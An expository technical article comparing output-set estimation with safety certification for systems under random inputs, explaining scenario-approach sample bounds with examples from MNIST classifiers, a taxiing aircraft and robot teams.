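# Estimating the Output Set or Certifying the Safe Set: Two Ways to Verify Random System Outputs from Samples

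## Two questions about a random output

Sampling-based verification checks systems whose inputs are random. An engineer runs the system many times on randomly drawn inputs, records the outputs, and infers from them what a further output is likely to be. The method suits neural networks and computer-controlled vehicles, which are often too complicated to analyse directly, because it only requires running them. Its conclusions, however, hold only with a stated probability.

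Suppose a neural network receives a picture of a handwritten 7 and returns ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. If random noise disturbs every pixel, each noisy copy of the picture produces a slightly different list of scores. We can then ask where the output can land in the ten-dimensional space of scores, and how likely 7 is to still score highest. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, asked the second question about a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 to each pixel of a 7, required a correct answer with probability at least 0.99, and concluded that the network did not meet this requirement. Much milder noise can also cause errors. Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, cite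 earlier experiments in which small uniform noise led image classifiers to err well over 10% of the time.

### Outputs, safe outputs and covers

Let the system be a function f and its noisy input be X, drawn from a probability distribution. The random output is then Y = f(X). The output set contains every output the system can produce from inputs in the distribution's support, which is roughly the region over which the noise spreads. For a system that evolves in time, the output set is usually called the reachable set. Another SAVER example involves such a system, a small aircraft that taxis along a runway and steers by a noisy camera image. The output is its sideways distance from the centreline after 100 metres.

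The safe set contains the outputs that the engineer has declared acceptable before the test. For the taxiing aircraft, it is every position within one metre of the centreline; for the classifier, it is every list of scores in which 7 has the highest score. The safety level s(y) is a number that is zero or more exactly when the output y is safe, and larger values mean that y is further inside the safe set. Anderson and Sojoudi use a linear safety level, s(y) = aᵀy + b, where a is a list of weights and b is a constant. In the classifier, the natural choice is the margin, which is the score for 7 minus the score for a rival digit. The smallest of the nine margins can serve as the safety level for the whole list. The linear form can also handle a nonlinear safety calculation if one treats that calculation as the last layer of the network and applies a linear test to its result. Sivaramakrishnan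 and colleagues use the signed distance to the boundary of the safe set, but with the opposite sign, so negative values are safe.

The last definition is of an ε-cover, an estimate of the output set that contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε is the violation probability the engineer will tolerate, say 0.05 or 0.001. A cover can contain points that no input produces (the entire output space is a cover, though not a useful one), and it can leave out outputs that are possible but rare. A rare output may lie far from all the common ones. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that an estimate can therefore miss very little probability and still be badly wrong about the shape of the output set.

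### Three safety levels

The comparison between the two questions turns on three numbers. The worst-case level, r*, is the lowest safety level anywhere in the output set:

r* = inf { s(y) : y in the output set }

(The infimum, inf, is the minimum, or the value that the levels approach if no minimum exists.) If r* is zero or more, every possible output is safe. The estimated level, r̂(Ŷ), is the same lowest value taken over a set Ŷ that the engineer puts in place of the output set, generally because the true one is too irregular to compute:

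r̂(Ŷ) = inf { s(y) : y in Ŷ }

The probabilistic level, r̄(ε), is the highest level that the random output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

r̄(ε) = sup { r : P(s(Y) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε }

It is zero or more exactly when the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Anderson and Sojoudi call these numbers the deterministic, approximate and probabilistic robustness levels.

A made-up classifier shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that the only thing of interest is the margin between 7 and 1, and that under noise this margin is equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 9.8. The worst-case level is then −0.2, so the classifier can go wrong. It does so with probability 0.2/10, or 2%. For ε = 0.05 the engineer may ignore the lowest 5% of margins, a stretch of length 0.5, and the probabilistic level is 0.3. At that tolerance the classifier passes. For ε = 0.01 the ignorable stretch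 has length only 0.1, the probabilistic level is −0.1, and the classifier fails. The estimated level depends on the interval that the engineer chooses to stand in for the output set:

| Estimated interval | Probability that it contains a new margin | Estimated level r̂ | Shows safety at ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 10 | 1.00 | −1 | No |
| −0.2 to 9.3 | 0.95 | −0.2 | No |
| 0.1 to 9.8 | 0.97 | 0.1 | Yes |
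| 0.3 to 9.8 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 to 9 | 0.80 | 1 | No, since it is not a 0.05-cover |

The intervals from −0.2 to 9.3 and from 0.3 to 9.8 both have length 9.5, and no shorter interval is a 0.05-cover, so they are equally good estimates of where the margin falls. But only the interval from 0.3 to 9.8 shows that the classifier is safe. The interval from 1 to 9 has the highest estimated level of all, but it is not evidence of safety because it leaves out a fifth of the outputs.

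The gap between the worst case and the likely case can be extreme with real noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in principle it can turn a picture of a 7 into any other picture, including a 1. Any classifier that recognises a 1 therefore has a negative worst-case level, however rarely the noise produces that picture. The effect is milder with bounded noise. In the longer technical report on their method, which has the same title as the published paper, Anderson and Sojoudi examined two small MNIST networks for which the smallest pixel change able to cause an error averaged about 0.07 over ten images. They then applied larger uniform noise, up to 0.1 on each pixel. Their lower bounds on r̄(0.001) were still positive, averaging 10.25 for one network and 12.57 for the other. These averages do not establish that any single image had both a harmful perturbation within the noise limit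 and a positive probabilistic level, but they are what one would expect if harmful perturbations exist and random noise almost never produces them.

Which level matters depends on where the noise comes from. An adversary who chooses the perturbation will look for the worst one, so r* is the relevant level, and a certificate based on r̄(ε) may give no protection. A small tolerated risk is easier to justify for sensor noise or wind. Anderson and Sojoudi cite the International Organization for Standardization's guide on safety, according to which absolute safety does not exist and the aim should be a tolerable risk. They say explicitly that the two settings need separate methods.

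### From a cover to a certificate

In the table, every interval that is a 0.05-cover has an estimated level of at most 0.3, the probabilistic level. This is an instance of a general rule, which Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, proved in a few lines: if Ŷ is an ε-cover, then r̂(Ŷ) ≤ r̄(ε). By definition, every point of Ŷ has a safety level of at least r̂(Ŷ). So whenever the random output falls in Ŷ, its safety level is at least r̂(Ŷ), and therefore

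1 − ε ≤ P(Y in Ŷ) ≤ P(s(Y) ≥ r̂(Ŷ)).

The random output thus reaches the level r̂(Ŷ) with probability at least 1 − ε. Since r̄(ε) is the highest level with that property, it is at least r̂(Ŷ).

If an ε-cover lies wholly inside the safe set, its estimated level is zero or more. The probabilistic level is then also zero or more, so the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. An engineer with a good enough estimate of where the output lands may therefore not need a separate safety analysis.

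The converse does not hold. When a cover extends outside the safe set, its estimated level is negative, and a negative lower bound does not determine whether r̄(ε) is negative. The system may be unsafe, or the cover may include unsafe points that the outputs seldom or never reach. If the system is safe at the chosen tolerance, a suitable cover always exists, because the safe set is then itself an ε-cover. A best cover for this purpose is the set of all points whose safety level is at least r̄(ε), for which the estimated and probabilistic levels are equal. With a linear safety level, that set is a half-space, so it gives almost no idea of where the outputs are. Engineers who want to locate the outputs instead fit a compact shape, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, which can extend outside the safe set even when it fits the data closely. A later section gives worked examples.

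### Two layers of probability

So far we have treated the distribution of the output as known. An engineer with a real network has only a finite sample, which can be misleading. Under a stricter requirement of ε = 0.01, the made-up classifier, which errs 2% of the time, should fail. Suppose the engineer draws 100 noisy pictures and issues a certificate if the network gets all of them right. The chance of that is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%, so roughly one engineer in eight would certify a classifier that errs twice as often as the certificate allows. With 500 pictures, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000.

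The failure probability of the procedure, δ, is a cap on this kind of bad luck. It limits the probability that the sample was so unrepresentative that the stated guarantee is false, and the cap has to hold for every system, including one whose error rate is only just above ε. (For such a borderline classifier, 500 pictures leave a chance of about 0.7% of a false certificate in the example above.) Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, speak of two layers of probability, one for the accuracy of the prediction and one for confidence in the sample. Let V(Ŷ) be the probability that a new output falls outside the estimated set Ŷ. The guarantee then has the form

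P(V(Ŷ) > ε) ≤ δ,

where the outer probability refers to the drawing of the N samples and the one inside V refers to the next output. The phrase in their title, "probably approximately correct", comes from learning theory and keeps the same order: "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Many papers, theirs among them, write β where this text has δ.

Combining ε and δ into one number loses information. Compare a guarantee with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 to one with the values swapped. If the sampling and the next output are counted as a single experiment, the chance that the new output falls outside the estimated set is at most ε + δ, which is the same for both guarantees. But under the first, practically every engineer who follows the procedure gets a set that misses at most one output in twenty. Under the second, about nineteen engineers in twenty get a set that misses at most one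 output in 100,000, and the remaining one may have a much worse set with no way of telling. The risk that δ limits also arises only once, when the engineer draws the sample, while the risk that ε limits recurs with every new input.

In practice δ is usually far smaller than ε. *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, a 2016 paper on the sampling method explained in the next section, treats each run of the procedure as a trial that ends in success or failure, and calls it "practical certainty" when failure is very improbable. Reducing δ adds relatively few samples, because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/ε. Anderson and Sojoudi could therefore keep δ at 0.00001 in the MNIST experiments in their technical report while they varied ε between 0.001 and 0.25.

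### Two traditions

Reachability analysis, which developed around the control of moving systems, studies where outputs can land. Its classical methods compute the reachable set from the equations of motion and give deterministic guarantees, but Liu and colleagues note that they scale poorly as the number of state variables grows, which is a large part of the appeal of sampling. Robustness certification studies how likely an output is to be safe. Most of that literature deals with adversarial inputs, though some of it assumes random noise. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, used sampled margins to bound the probability of misclassification and did not try to describe the output set. Work on the probability of safety also continues outside the sampling literature. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification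 of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network with random inputs meets its safety constraints.

In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi compared the two traditions for neural networks, calling them localization and certification. They agreed that an exact output set would settle the safety question, but objected that the set is generally intractable to compute and that finding its least safe point is usually also a hard optimisation problem. They therefore used samples to solve a single optimisation problem for finding an ε-cover with a high estimated level and a small size, with an adjustable weight on size.

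## How the scenario approach turns samples into a guarantee

Finding the probabilistic level and fitting a small ε-cover are both optimisation problems with a probability in the constraint. The general form has p numbers to choose, collected in a list θ, a cost c(θ), and a requirement g(θ, y) ≤ 0 that the choice should meet for an output y:

minimise c(θ) subject to P(g(θ, Y) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Specialists call this a chance-constrained program. Charnes and Cooper worked on such programs in the 1950s, and most are still very hard to solve exactly. One difficulty is that an engineer who has only samples cannot compute the probability. Another is that the acceptable values of θ may not form a single connected region. Suppose a system has three equally likely outputs, 0, 5 and 10, and an interval of length 6 must contain at least two of them. An interval centred between 2 and 3 contains 0 and 5,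 and one centred between 7 and 8 contains 5 and 10, but one centred at 5 contains only the middle output. The acceptable centres therefore form two separate regions, although the requirement for any single output is simple (the centre must lie within 3 of it). With thousands of outputs there can be a huge number of regions, and a solver may return a solution from a poor one.

The engineer could avoid probabilities by imposing the requirement on every possible output. That usually means infinitely many constraints, and a very rare case can then determine the answer. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, give an extreme example in which the goal is to minimize a number that must be at least a million in one case out of a million and at least zero in all the others. The worst-case answer is a million, but if the tolerated violation probability is even slightly above one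 in a million, the answer is zero.

Their alternative, the scenario approach, is to draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N and impose one constraint for each:

minimise c(θ) subject to g(θ, yᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

If c and g are convex in θ, standard software can solve this program. Convexity of g implies that the values of θ that suit a given output form a region without dents or gaps. The system f can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because it produces its outputs before the optimisation starts.

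The answer, θ̂, meets the requirement for all N sampled outputs. The next step is to bound V(θ̂), the probability that θ̂ fails to meet it for a new output.

### One parameter

The simplest scenario program is meant to find a safety level that the output will probably reach. It maximises a number r subject to r ≤ s(yᵢ) for every sampled output, so the answer is m, the smallest of the N sampled levels. The guarantee is false if the safety level of a new output falls below m with probability greater than ε.

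This happens exactly when m is greater than r̄(ε), because r̄(ε) is the highest level that the output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε. And since m is the smallest of the sampled levels, it is greater than r̄(ε) only if all N of them are. Each one exceeds r̄(ε) with probability at most 1 − ε. (If the probability were larger, the output would also reach some slightly higher level with probability at least 1 − ε, and r̄(ε) would not be the highest.) The samples are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

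P(V(m) > ε) = P(s(Y) > r̄(ε))^N ≤ (1 − ε)^N.

To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the engineer needs N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the right-hand side is 109.3, so 110 samples are enough. The argument holds for any output distribution, even an unknown one. If the safety level has a continuous distribution, the bound is an equality, so 109 samples would be too few.

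### Several parameters and support constraints

In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the corresponding result for any convex scenario program with p parameters:

P(V(θ̂) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The sum is the tail of a binomial distribution and equals the probability that fewer than p of the N samples land in a region of probability ε. With p = 1, only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, as in the derivation above.

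The number of parameters, p, appears because only a few samples determine the answer. A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the answer. In the one-parameter program, the only support constraint comes from the output with the smallest safety level. The smallest disc around a set of points has three parameters, two for the centre and one for the radius, and two or three points on its edge determine it. In general, a convex program with p parameters has at most p support constraints.

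The formula follows from counting them. Suppose that there are always exactly p. Pick any p of the N outputs, solve the program with those alone, and let v be the violation probability of the answer. These p outputs are the support constraints of the full program if the answer also suits the other N − p outputs, which has probability (1 − v)^(N − p). There are C(N, p) possible choices and exactly one of them is right, so

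C(N, p) ∫ (1 − v)^(N − p) dF(v) = 1,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and F is the distribution of v over random draws of p outputs. This equation has to hold for every N from p upwards, and the only distribution that satisfies all of these conditions is F(v) = v^p. If we integrate only over v > ε, we get the probability of a false guarantee, and repeated integration by parts turns it into the binomial sum. So all programs that always have p support constraints have exactly the same failure probability, whatever the system. Campi and Garatti then showed that programs with fewer support constraints can only do better.

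The earlier bounds were much weaker. Calafiore and Campi showed in 2004 that the average violation probability is at most p/(N + 1). A non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε, so N ≥ p/(εδ) − 1 samples are enough, which grows in proportion to 1/δ. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) improved the bound on the failure probability to C(N, p)(1 − ε)^(N − p), which can still be far too large. For the smallest disc around 1,650 points, the 2008 formula gives a probability of about 0.00001 that the disc misses more than 1% of the distribution. The 2006 formula gives 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

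The binomial sum has to be solved for N numerically. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler sufficient condition:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p).

The table shows how many samples each bound requires for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Bound | p = 1 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi, 2004 | 999,999 | 9,999,999 |
| Calafiore and Campi, 2006 | 159 | 579 |
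| Campi and colleagues, 2009 (simple formula) | 251 | 431 |
| Campi and Garatti, 2008 (binomial sum) | 110 | 285 |

With one parameter, the simple formula requires more than twice as many samples as necessary, and it is even looser than the bound from 2006. Most of the excess comes from the factor of 2 and the added p, which allow one formula to cover every p. Rounding (1 − ε)^N up to e^(−εN) would by itself raise the number of samples only from 110 to 116. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) still uses the simple formula to find regions in which a controller can probably keep an unknown system for one more step. The excess hardly matters when each sample is a quick simulation, but solving the binomial sum is worthwhile when each sample is a test flight.

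Bounds based on p can be looser than necessary. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) gives better ones for problems in which the uncertain constraint leaves some directions of θ unrestricted. The support-constraint argument applies only to the optimal value θ̂, so an engineer who replaces θ̂ with another value that fits all the samples cannot rely on it. Older sample-size bounds from statistical learning theory still apply in that case, because they hold for every θ that satisfies the sampled constraints.

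### Discarding samples

A program that enforces every sampled constraint is usually more cautious than necessary. In the one-parameter case with 110 samples and a continuous distribution, a new output falls below m with an average probability of 1/111, about 0.9%, although the engineer was willing to accept 10%. One bad sample can easily make a system fail the test even though it is safe at the 10% tolerance.

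The remedy is to draw more samples and discard some of the worst. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved that if k of the N samples are discarded, the violation probability is at most ε, except with probability δ, provided that

C(k + p − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + p − 1.

With one parameter, the factor in front of the sum is 1, and the answer is the (k + 1)th smallest safety level. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, being able to discard one sample requires 136 samples instead of 110. The benefit of discarding grows with N. Campi and Garatti compare two one-parameter designs for ε = 0.2. The first uses 15 samples and discards none, and the second uses 552 and discards 93. Both give a false guarantee about 3.5% of the time, but the average violation probability is about 6% in the first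 and 17% in the second, so the second uses much more of the 20% that the engineer allowed.

The engineer can use any rule to choose which samples to discard, including a greedy one that removes them one at a time, as long as the final answer violates every discarded constraint. The bound includes the factor C(k + p − 1, k) because, with several parameters, many answers can violate exactly k samples, and the bound has to hold even for a rule that always picks the riskiest of them. Cannon (2017) obtained tighter bounds by selecting the samples at random instead of by greedy or optimal discarding.

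A regression example in the 2010 paper shows the trade-off. Campi and Garatti fitted a strip around a cubic curve, using five parameters, to 2,000 data points. The strip that contained all the points had a width of 6.08, and the guaranteed bound on the probability of missing a new point was 1.7%. After they discarded 90 points, the width fell to 2.06 and the bound rose to 9.7%. Even with 2,000 samples, the bound was about twice the share of points discarded, which was 4.5%. As N grows, the share of samples that can be discarded approaches ε.

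The formula assumes that k is fixed in advance. An engineer who wants to compare several values of k and then choose one must add up their failure probabilities. In the regression example there were ten values, each with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, for a total of 10⁻⁹. (With one parameter, discarding is closely related to conformal prediction, a connection that Dietrich and colleagues work out and that a later section takes up.)

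### Counting support constraints afterwards

When p is large, most problems have far fewer than p support constraints, and the binomial bound is then too pessimistic. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, therefore solve the program first, count the support constraints, and only then calculate the bound. If there are k of them, they find the number t between 0 and 1 that solves

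(δ/(N + 1)) × Σ C(j, k) t^(j − k) = C(N, k) t^(N − k), summed over j = k, …, N,

and set ε(k) = 1 − t. The violation probability is then at most ε(k), except with probability δ.

Campi and Garatti tested this on the smallest ball around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The ball has 101 parameters, so for δ = 10⁻⁶ the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 15.17% on the violation probability. Only 28 points were support constraints, so the new bound was 6.71%. Because they had generated the points themselves, they could also calculate the true probability of a new point falling outside the ball, which was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints stayed between 20 and 43, and the bound held every time.

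Campi and Garatti show that the new equation can't be replaced by the binomial formula with 28 in place of p, which would give 5.97%. The number 28 depends on the same random sample as the answer, so finding 28 support constraints in a problem that could have had 101 is weaker evidence than knowing beforehand that there would never be more than 28. In this example, though, the correction is less than one percentage point. In the one-parameter case, waiting to count the support constraints gains nothing, because a continuous distribution always produces exactly one.

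### Problems that are not convex

Without convexity, the number of support constraints no longer has a useful upper limit. Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019), in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, cite an extreme case in which every sample is a support constraint, so the binomial formula guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 1. They add that solvers often find only a local optimum of a non-convex problem, whereas the classical theory applies to the global optimum. For years, researchers considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems.

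Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) found a bound that avoids these difficulties. Suppose that some k of the N samples would have produced the same answer on their own. The other N − k samples then act as a test that the answer has passed. For a particular group of k samples, the probability that its answer has a violation probability above ε(k) and still passes is at most (1 − ε(k))^(N − k). There are C(N, k) such groups and N possible values of k from 0 to N − 1. If each value of k gets an equal share of δ, we need C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))^(N − k) = δ/N, and therefore

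ε(k) = 1 − (δ / (N × C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k)).

The argument does not rely on convexity, so any algorithm can produce the answer, even one that stops at a local optimum, as long as the answer satisfies all the sampled constraints. But the engineer must find a small group of samples that reproduces the answer. According to Geng and colleagues, the only known general way to find the smallest group is to try all 2^N subsets. However, any group that reproduces the answer gives a valid bound, though a larger group gives a weaker bound.

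In *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024) used a slightly sharper form of the formula to estimate where a chaotic oscillator ends up. They divided a square into 400 cells, ran 1,000 simulations, and took the union of all cells that contained at least one end point. One sample from each of the 67 occupied cells reproduces this union, and with δ = 10⁻⁹ the bound was 25.1%. This program happens to be convex, so the binomial formula also applies, but with p = 400 it gives only about 49%. With 5,000 simulations, the bound from the occupied cells fell to 7.8%.

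The 2018 formula is loose because it counts every group of k samples separately. For the ball in 100 dimensions it would give 13.9%, about twice the wait-and-judge bound. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2024) showed that the wait-and-judge results also hold without convexity. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) states the resulting bound, which comes from almost the same equation as before and again gives 6.71% for the ball. The extra generality loosens the guarantee more in small problems. In the one-parameter program with 110 samples and δ = 0.00001, the classical binomial theorem guarantees a violation probability of at most 10%, the newer general bound 14.5% and the 2018 formula 17.5%. The binomial theorem is therefore the better choice when the problem is known to be convex and has few parameters.

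Carè and colleagues also extend the method to properties not used in the optimisation. For example, after fitting a set to sampled outputs, an engineer could ask how likely a new output is to be unsafe. The engineer only needs to add the number of unsafe samples to the number of support constraints and look up ε for the total, without new test data.

### What each version requires

| Version | Convex in θ? | Further conditions | When is the bound known? |
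|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial theorem | Yes | A unique answer | Before sampling |
| Discarding | Yes | A unique answer that violates every discarded constraint | Before sampling, if k is fixed |
| Wait-and-judge | Yes | A unique answer that the support constraints reproduce on their own | After solving |
| General bound | No | A consistent procedure | After solving |

The engineer can easily ensure uniqueness by choosing the value of θ closest to the origin when several are equally good, or by applying another convex tie-break rule fixed in advance. The extra condition for wait-and-judge is harder to ensure. Suppose a coarse sensor reports the same lowest safety level for two samples. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is a support constraint. The number of support constraints is then zero, although the answer depends on the data. The general bound avoids this problem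 because it counts the smallest group of samples that reproduces the answer, which here has one member.

Carè and colleagues call a procedure consistent if its answer does not depend on the order of the samples, stays the same when samples it already suits are added, and changes when a sample it does not suit is added. Taking the smallest safety level meets all three conditions, but taking the average does not, because almost any new sample would shift it.

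All four versions need independent samples from the distribution that future outputs will follow. Successive positions of an aircraft during one taxi run are not independent, because each depends on the one before. To get a thousand samples, the engineer has to repeat the whole run a thousand times, with fresh noise each time, and take one output from each run.

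## Certifying safety from one score per output

The simplest certificate does not require estimating the output set. It is the one-parameter scenario program from the previous section, in which the engineer reports m, the smallest of N sampled safety levels, and the system passes if m is zero or more. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the test takes 1,146 runs.

That number is the same whether the network's output has two dimensions or a thousand, because the calculation uses only one score per output.

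### From half-spaces to the smallest score

Anderson and Sojoudi derived this test from their program for finding an ε-cover with a high estimated level. They let the cover be any half-space cᵀy + d ≥ 0 and gave no weight to its size. In a space of ten scores, a half-space takes eleven numbers to describe (ten in c, plus d), so the program appears to have eleven parameters.

Only one of these parameters matters. The safe set is itself a half-space, aᵀy + b ≥ 0. If the cover's boundary is not parallel to the safe set's, or if it is parallel but the cover faces the other way, the cover contains points with arbitrarily low safety levels, and its estimated level is minus infinity. A cover is therefore useful only if a = μc for some positive number μ. The minimum of aᵀy over such a cover is −μd, so the estimated level is r = b − μd. The cover contains a sampled output yⱼ exactly when aᵀyⱼ + b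 ≥ r, so the problem reduces to the one-parameter program, whose solution is the smallest sampled safety level.

Anderson and Sojoudi's sample-size formula would require 451 samples with eleven parameters and 251 with one, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. They remark that the result "coincides with a heuristic one may first try using in practice". The statistics behind it are much older than the scenario approach. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) takes the exact one-parameter formula from Wilks's 1942 work on tolerance limits.

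*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) derives the same test from value-at-risk, a risk measure used in finance. The value-at-risk of a random loss is the smallest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. If the loss is the negative of the safety level, its value-at-risk is −r̄(ε), so negating an upper bound on the value-at-risk gives a lower bound on the probabilistic level. The paper estimates the value-at-risk by the largest sampled loss, which is the negative of the smallest sampled safety level, and uses the exact one-parameter formula for the sample size.

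Akella and colleagues tested the method on a simulated group of three wheeled robots with random starting positions and goals. A run counted as safe if the robots stayed at least 0.15 metres apart and came within 0.1 metres of their goals in 30 seconds. For ε = 0.0275 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 496 runs. They used 500, and the smallest safety level was 0.0103. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13% fell below that level. They then doubled the number of robots, kept the sample at 500 runs, and repeated the procedure 50 times. They estimated that the violation probability never exceeded about 1.5%, compared with the permitted 2.75%.

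### Counting passes and failures

An engineer could ignore the scores and only record whether each output is safe. If the true failure rate is above ε, the chance that N outputs are all safe is below (1 − ε)^N. Pass/fail counting with no failures therefore needs exactly as many samples as certifying safety from the smallest score.

The smallest score gives more information than a count of passes from the same samples. Suppose two classifiers both label 1,146 noisy pictures correctly, but the smallest margin is 0.01 for one and 10 for the other. Counting gives them identical certificates, even though a small error in the simulation could turn the first classifier's narrowest pass into a failure. If the engineer knows that the simulated margin is never off by more than 2, the second classifier still has a certified margin of 8.

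A negative result is also more useful when each run has a score. In the taxiing example of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, the aircraft had to end within one metre of the centreline with probability 0.9. The aircraft failed the test, and the worst of 126 simulated runs ended 2.25 metres away. The same runs therefore support a weaker guarantee, that the aircraft ends within 2.25 metres with probability at least 0.9. Counting is the natural choice when there is no meaningful score, such as when a person judges whether a run was acceptable.

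Zakrzewski proposed a Bayesian version of pass/fail counting for neural networks in 2004. It assumes at the start that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N passes and no failures, the probability that the failure rate is above ε is then (1 − ε)^(N + 1), so the Bayesian test needs one fewer sample than the ordinary one. In the Bayesian test, δ is the probability that a system that has passed is bad, and it depends on the starting assumption. In the ordinary test, δ instead limits the chance that a bad system passes, and this limit holds without any such assumption.

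Anderson and Sojoudi compared Zakrzewski's test with theirs on four digit classifiers, and the two certified the same share of pictures in every case. With noise of up to 0.5 on each pixel and ε = 0.001, for example, both certified 20% for the smallest network and 80% for the largest. The results agree because, when both tests use the same sample, each passes exactly when every sampled output is safe. The tests differ in the margin, which only the smallest score provides.

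### Safe sets with several faces

Many safe sets have more than one boundary. One of Anderson and Sojoudi's examples is a controller for a ten-node system that randomly loses communication links. The output is a pair of final states, and the first, y₁, must lie between −0.05 and 0, so the safe set is a strip with two boundaries.

They solved a separate program for each face and gave each program half of ε and half of δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 overall, and with discs as covers (three parameters each), each program needed 1,217 samples, or 2,434 in total. A new output falls outside each disc with probability at most 0.025, so it falls outside the overlap of the two discs with probability at most 0.05.

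If the only question is whether the output is safe, there is no need to split anything. The engineer can score each output by its worst face,

s(y) = min(y₁ + 0.05, −y₁),

and take the smallest score in the sample. That is a program with one parameter, and it takes 225 samples.

| Method, for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 | Samples |
|---|---|
| One score per output, from its worst face | 225 |
| One program with a separate level for each face | 279 |
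| Two half-space programs, exact formula | 2 × 483 |
| Two disc programs, binomial formula | 2 × 686 |
| Two disc programs, simple formula (Anderson and Sojoudi) | 2 × 1,217 |

Much of the difference comes from the simple formula and the extra parameters of the discs rather than from the second face. Anderson and Sojoudi also draw a fresh sample for each program, which is not strictly necessary. The failure probabilities of two guarantees add up to a valid bound on the overall failure probability even if both guarantees use the same data, so one sample of 1,217 could have been used for both programs.

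The gap widens quickly with more faces. A ten-digit classifier has nine faces, one for each rival digit. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, nine half-space programs would need 12,333 samples each, even with the exact formula, while using the smallest of the nine margins as the score requires 1,146.

The separate disc programs also give a region that contains the output. The worst-face score shows only that y₁ probably lies between −0.05 + m and −m, and it does not bound the second state, which the safe set ignores. The overlap of the two discs bounds both states. With a small weight on size, Anderson and Sojoudi obtained both a certificate and a reasonably compact region. The program with a separate level for each face needs 54 more samples than the single score and gives a margin for each face, but it does not bound the second state either.

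The faces may measure different things, such as metres and degrees, in which case the size of the smallest score depends on the units, though its sign does not. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues divide each face's score by the length of its weight vector, which turns it into a distance. They also point out that the safe set need not be convex, since the program only sets a threshold for the scores. A safe set with holes or separate pieces is no harder to test, as long as the engineer can compute a score for it.

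### Safe systems that fail the test

A certificate is rarely false, but a safe system often fails to get one. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand runs and the engineer tolerates one failure in a hundred. The test with 1,146 samples passes the system only if none of them fails, and the chance of that is 0.999 to the power 1,146, or about 32%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the system could fail only about once in 10,900 runs, which is less than a hundredth of the tolerated rate.

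The three-robot test by Akella and colleagues illustrates the problem. They repeated it 50 times and all 50 bounds were correct, but the lowest was −2.26, so at least one of the 50 samples failed to certify the system. Judging by the 20,000 extra runs, the failure rate was at most about 0.13%, roughly a twentieth of what the test allowed. At 0.13%, nearly half of all 500-run samples would contain a failure.

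The remedy is again to draw more samples and discard the k worst, so the system passes if at most k outputs are unsafe. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 when the true failure rate is 0.001.

| Failures allowed, k | Samples | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146 | 32% |
| 1 | 1,418 | 59% |
| 2 | 1,649 | 77% |
| 3 | 1,859 | 88% |
| 5 | 2,246 | 97% |

Roughly doubling the sample triples the chance of passing without changing the protection against bad systems. An engineer can avoid some of the extra runs by planning to stop after 1,146 runs if there has been no failure, after 1,418 if there has been at most one, and so on down the table. The five failure probabilities add up to at most 5δ, or 0.00005, an increase that hardly matters when δ is so small.

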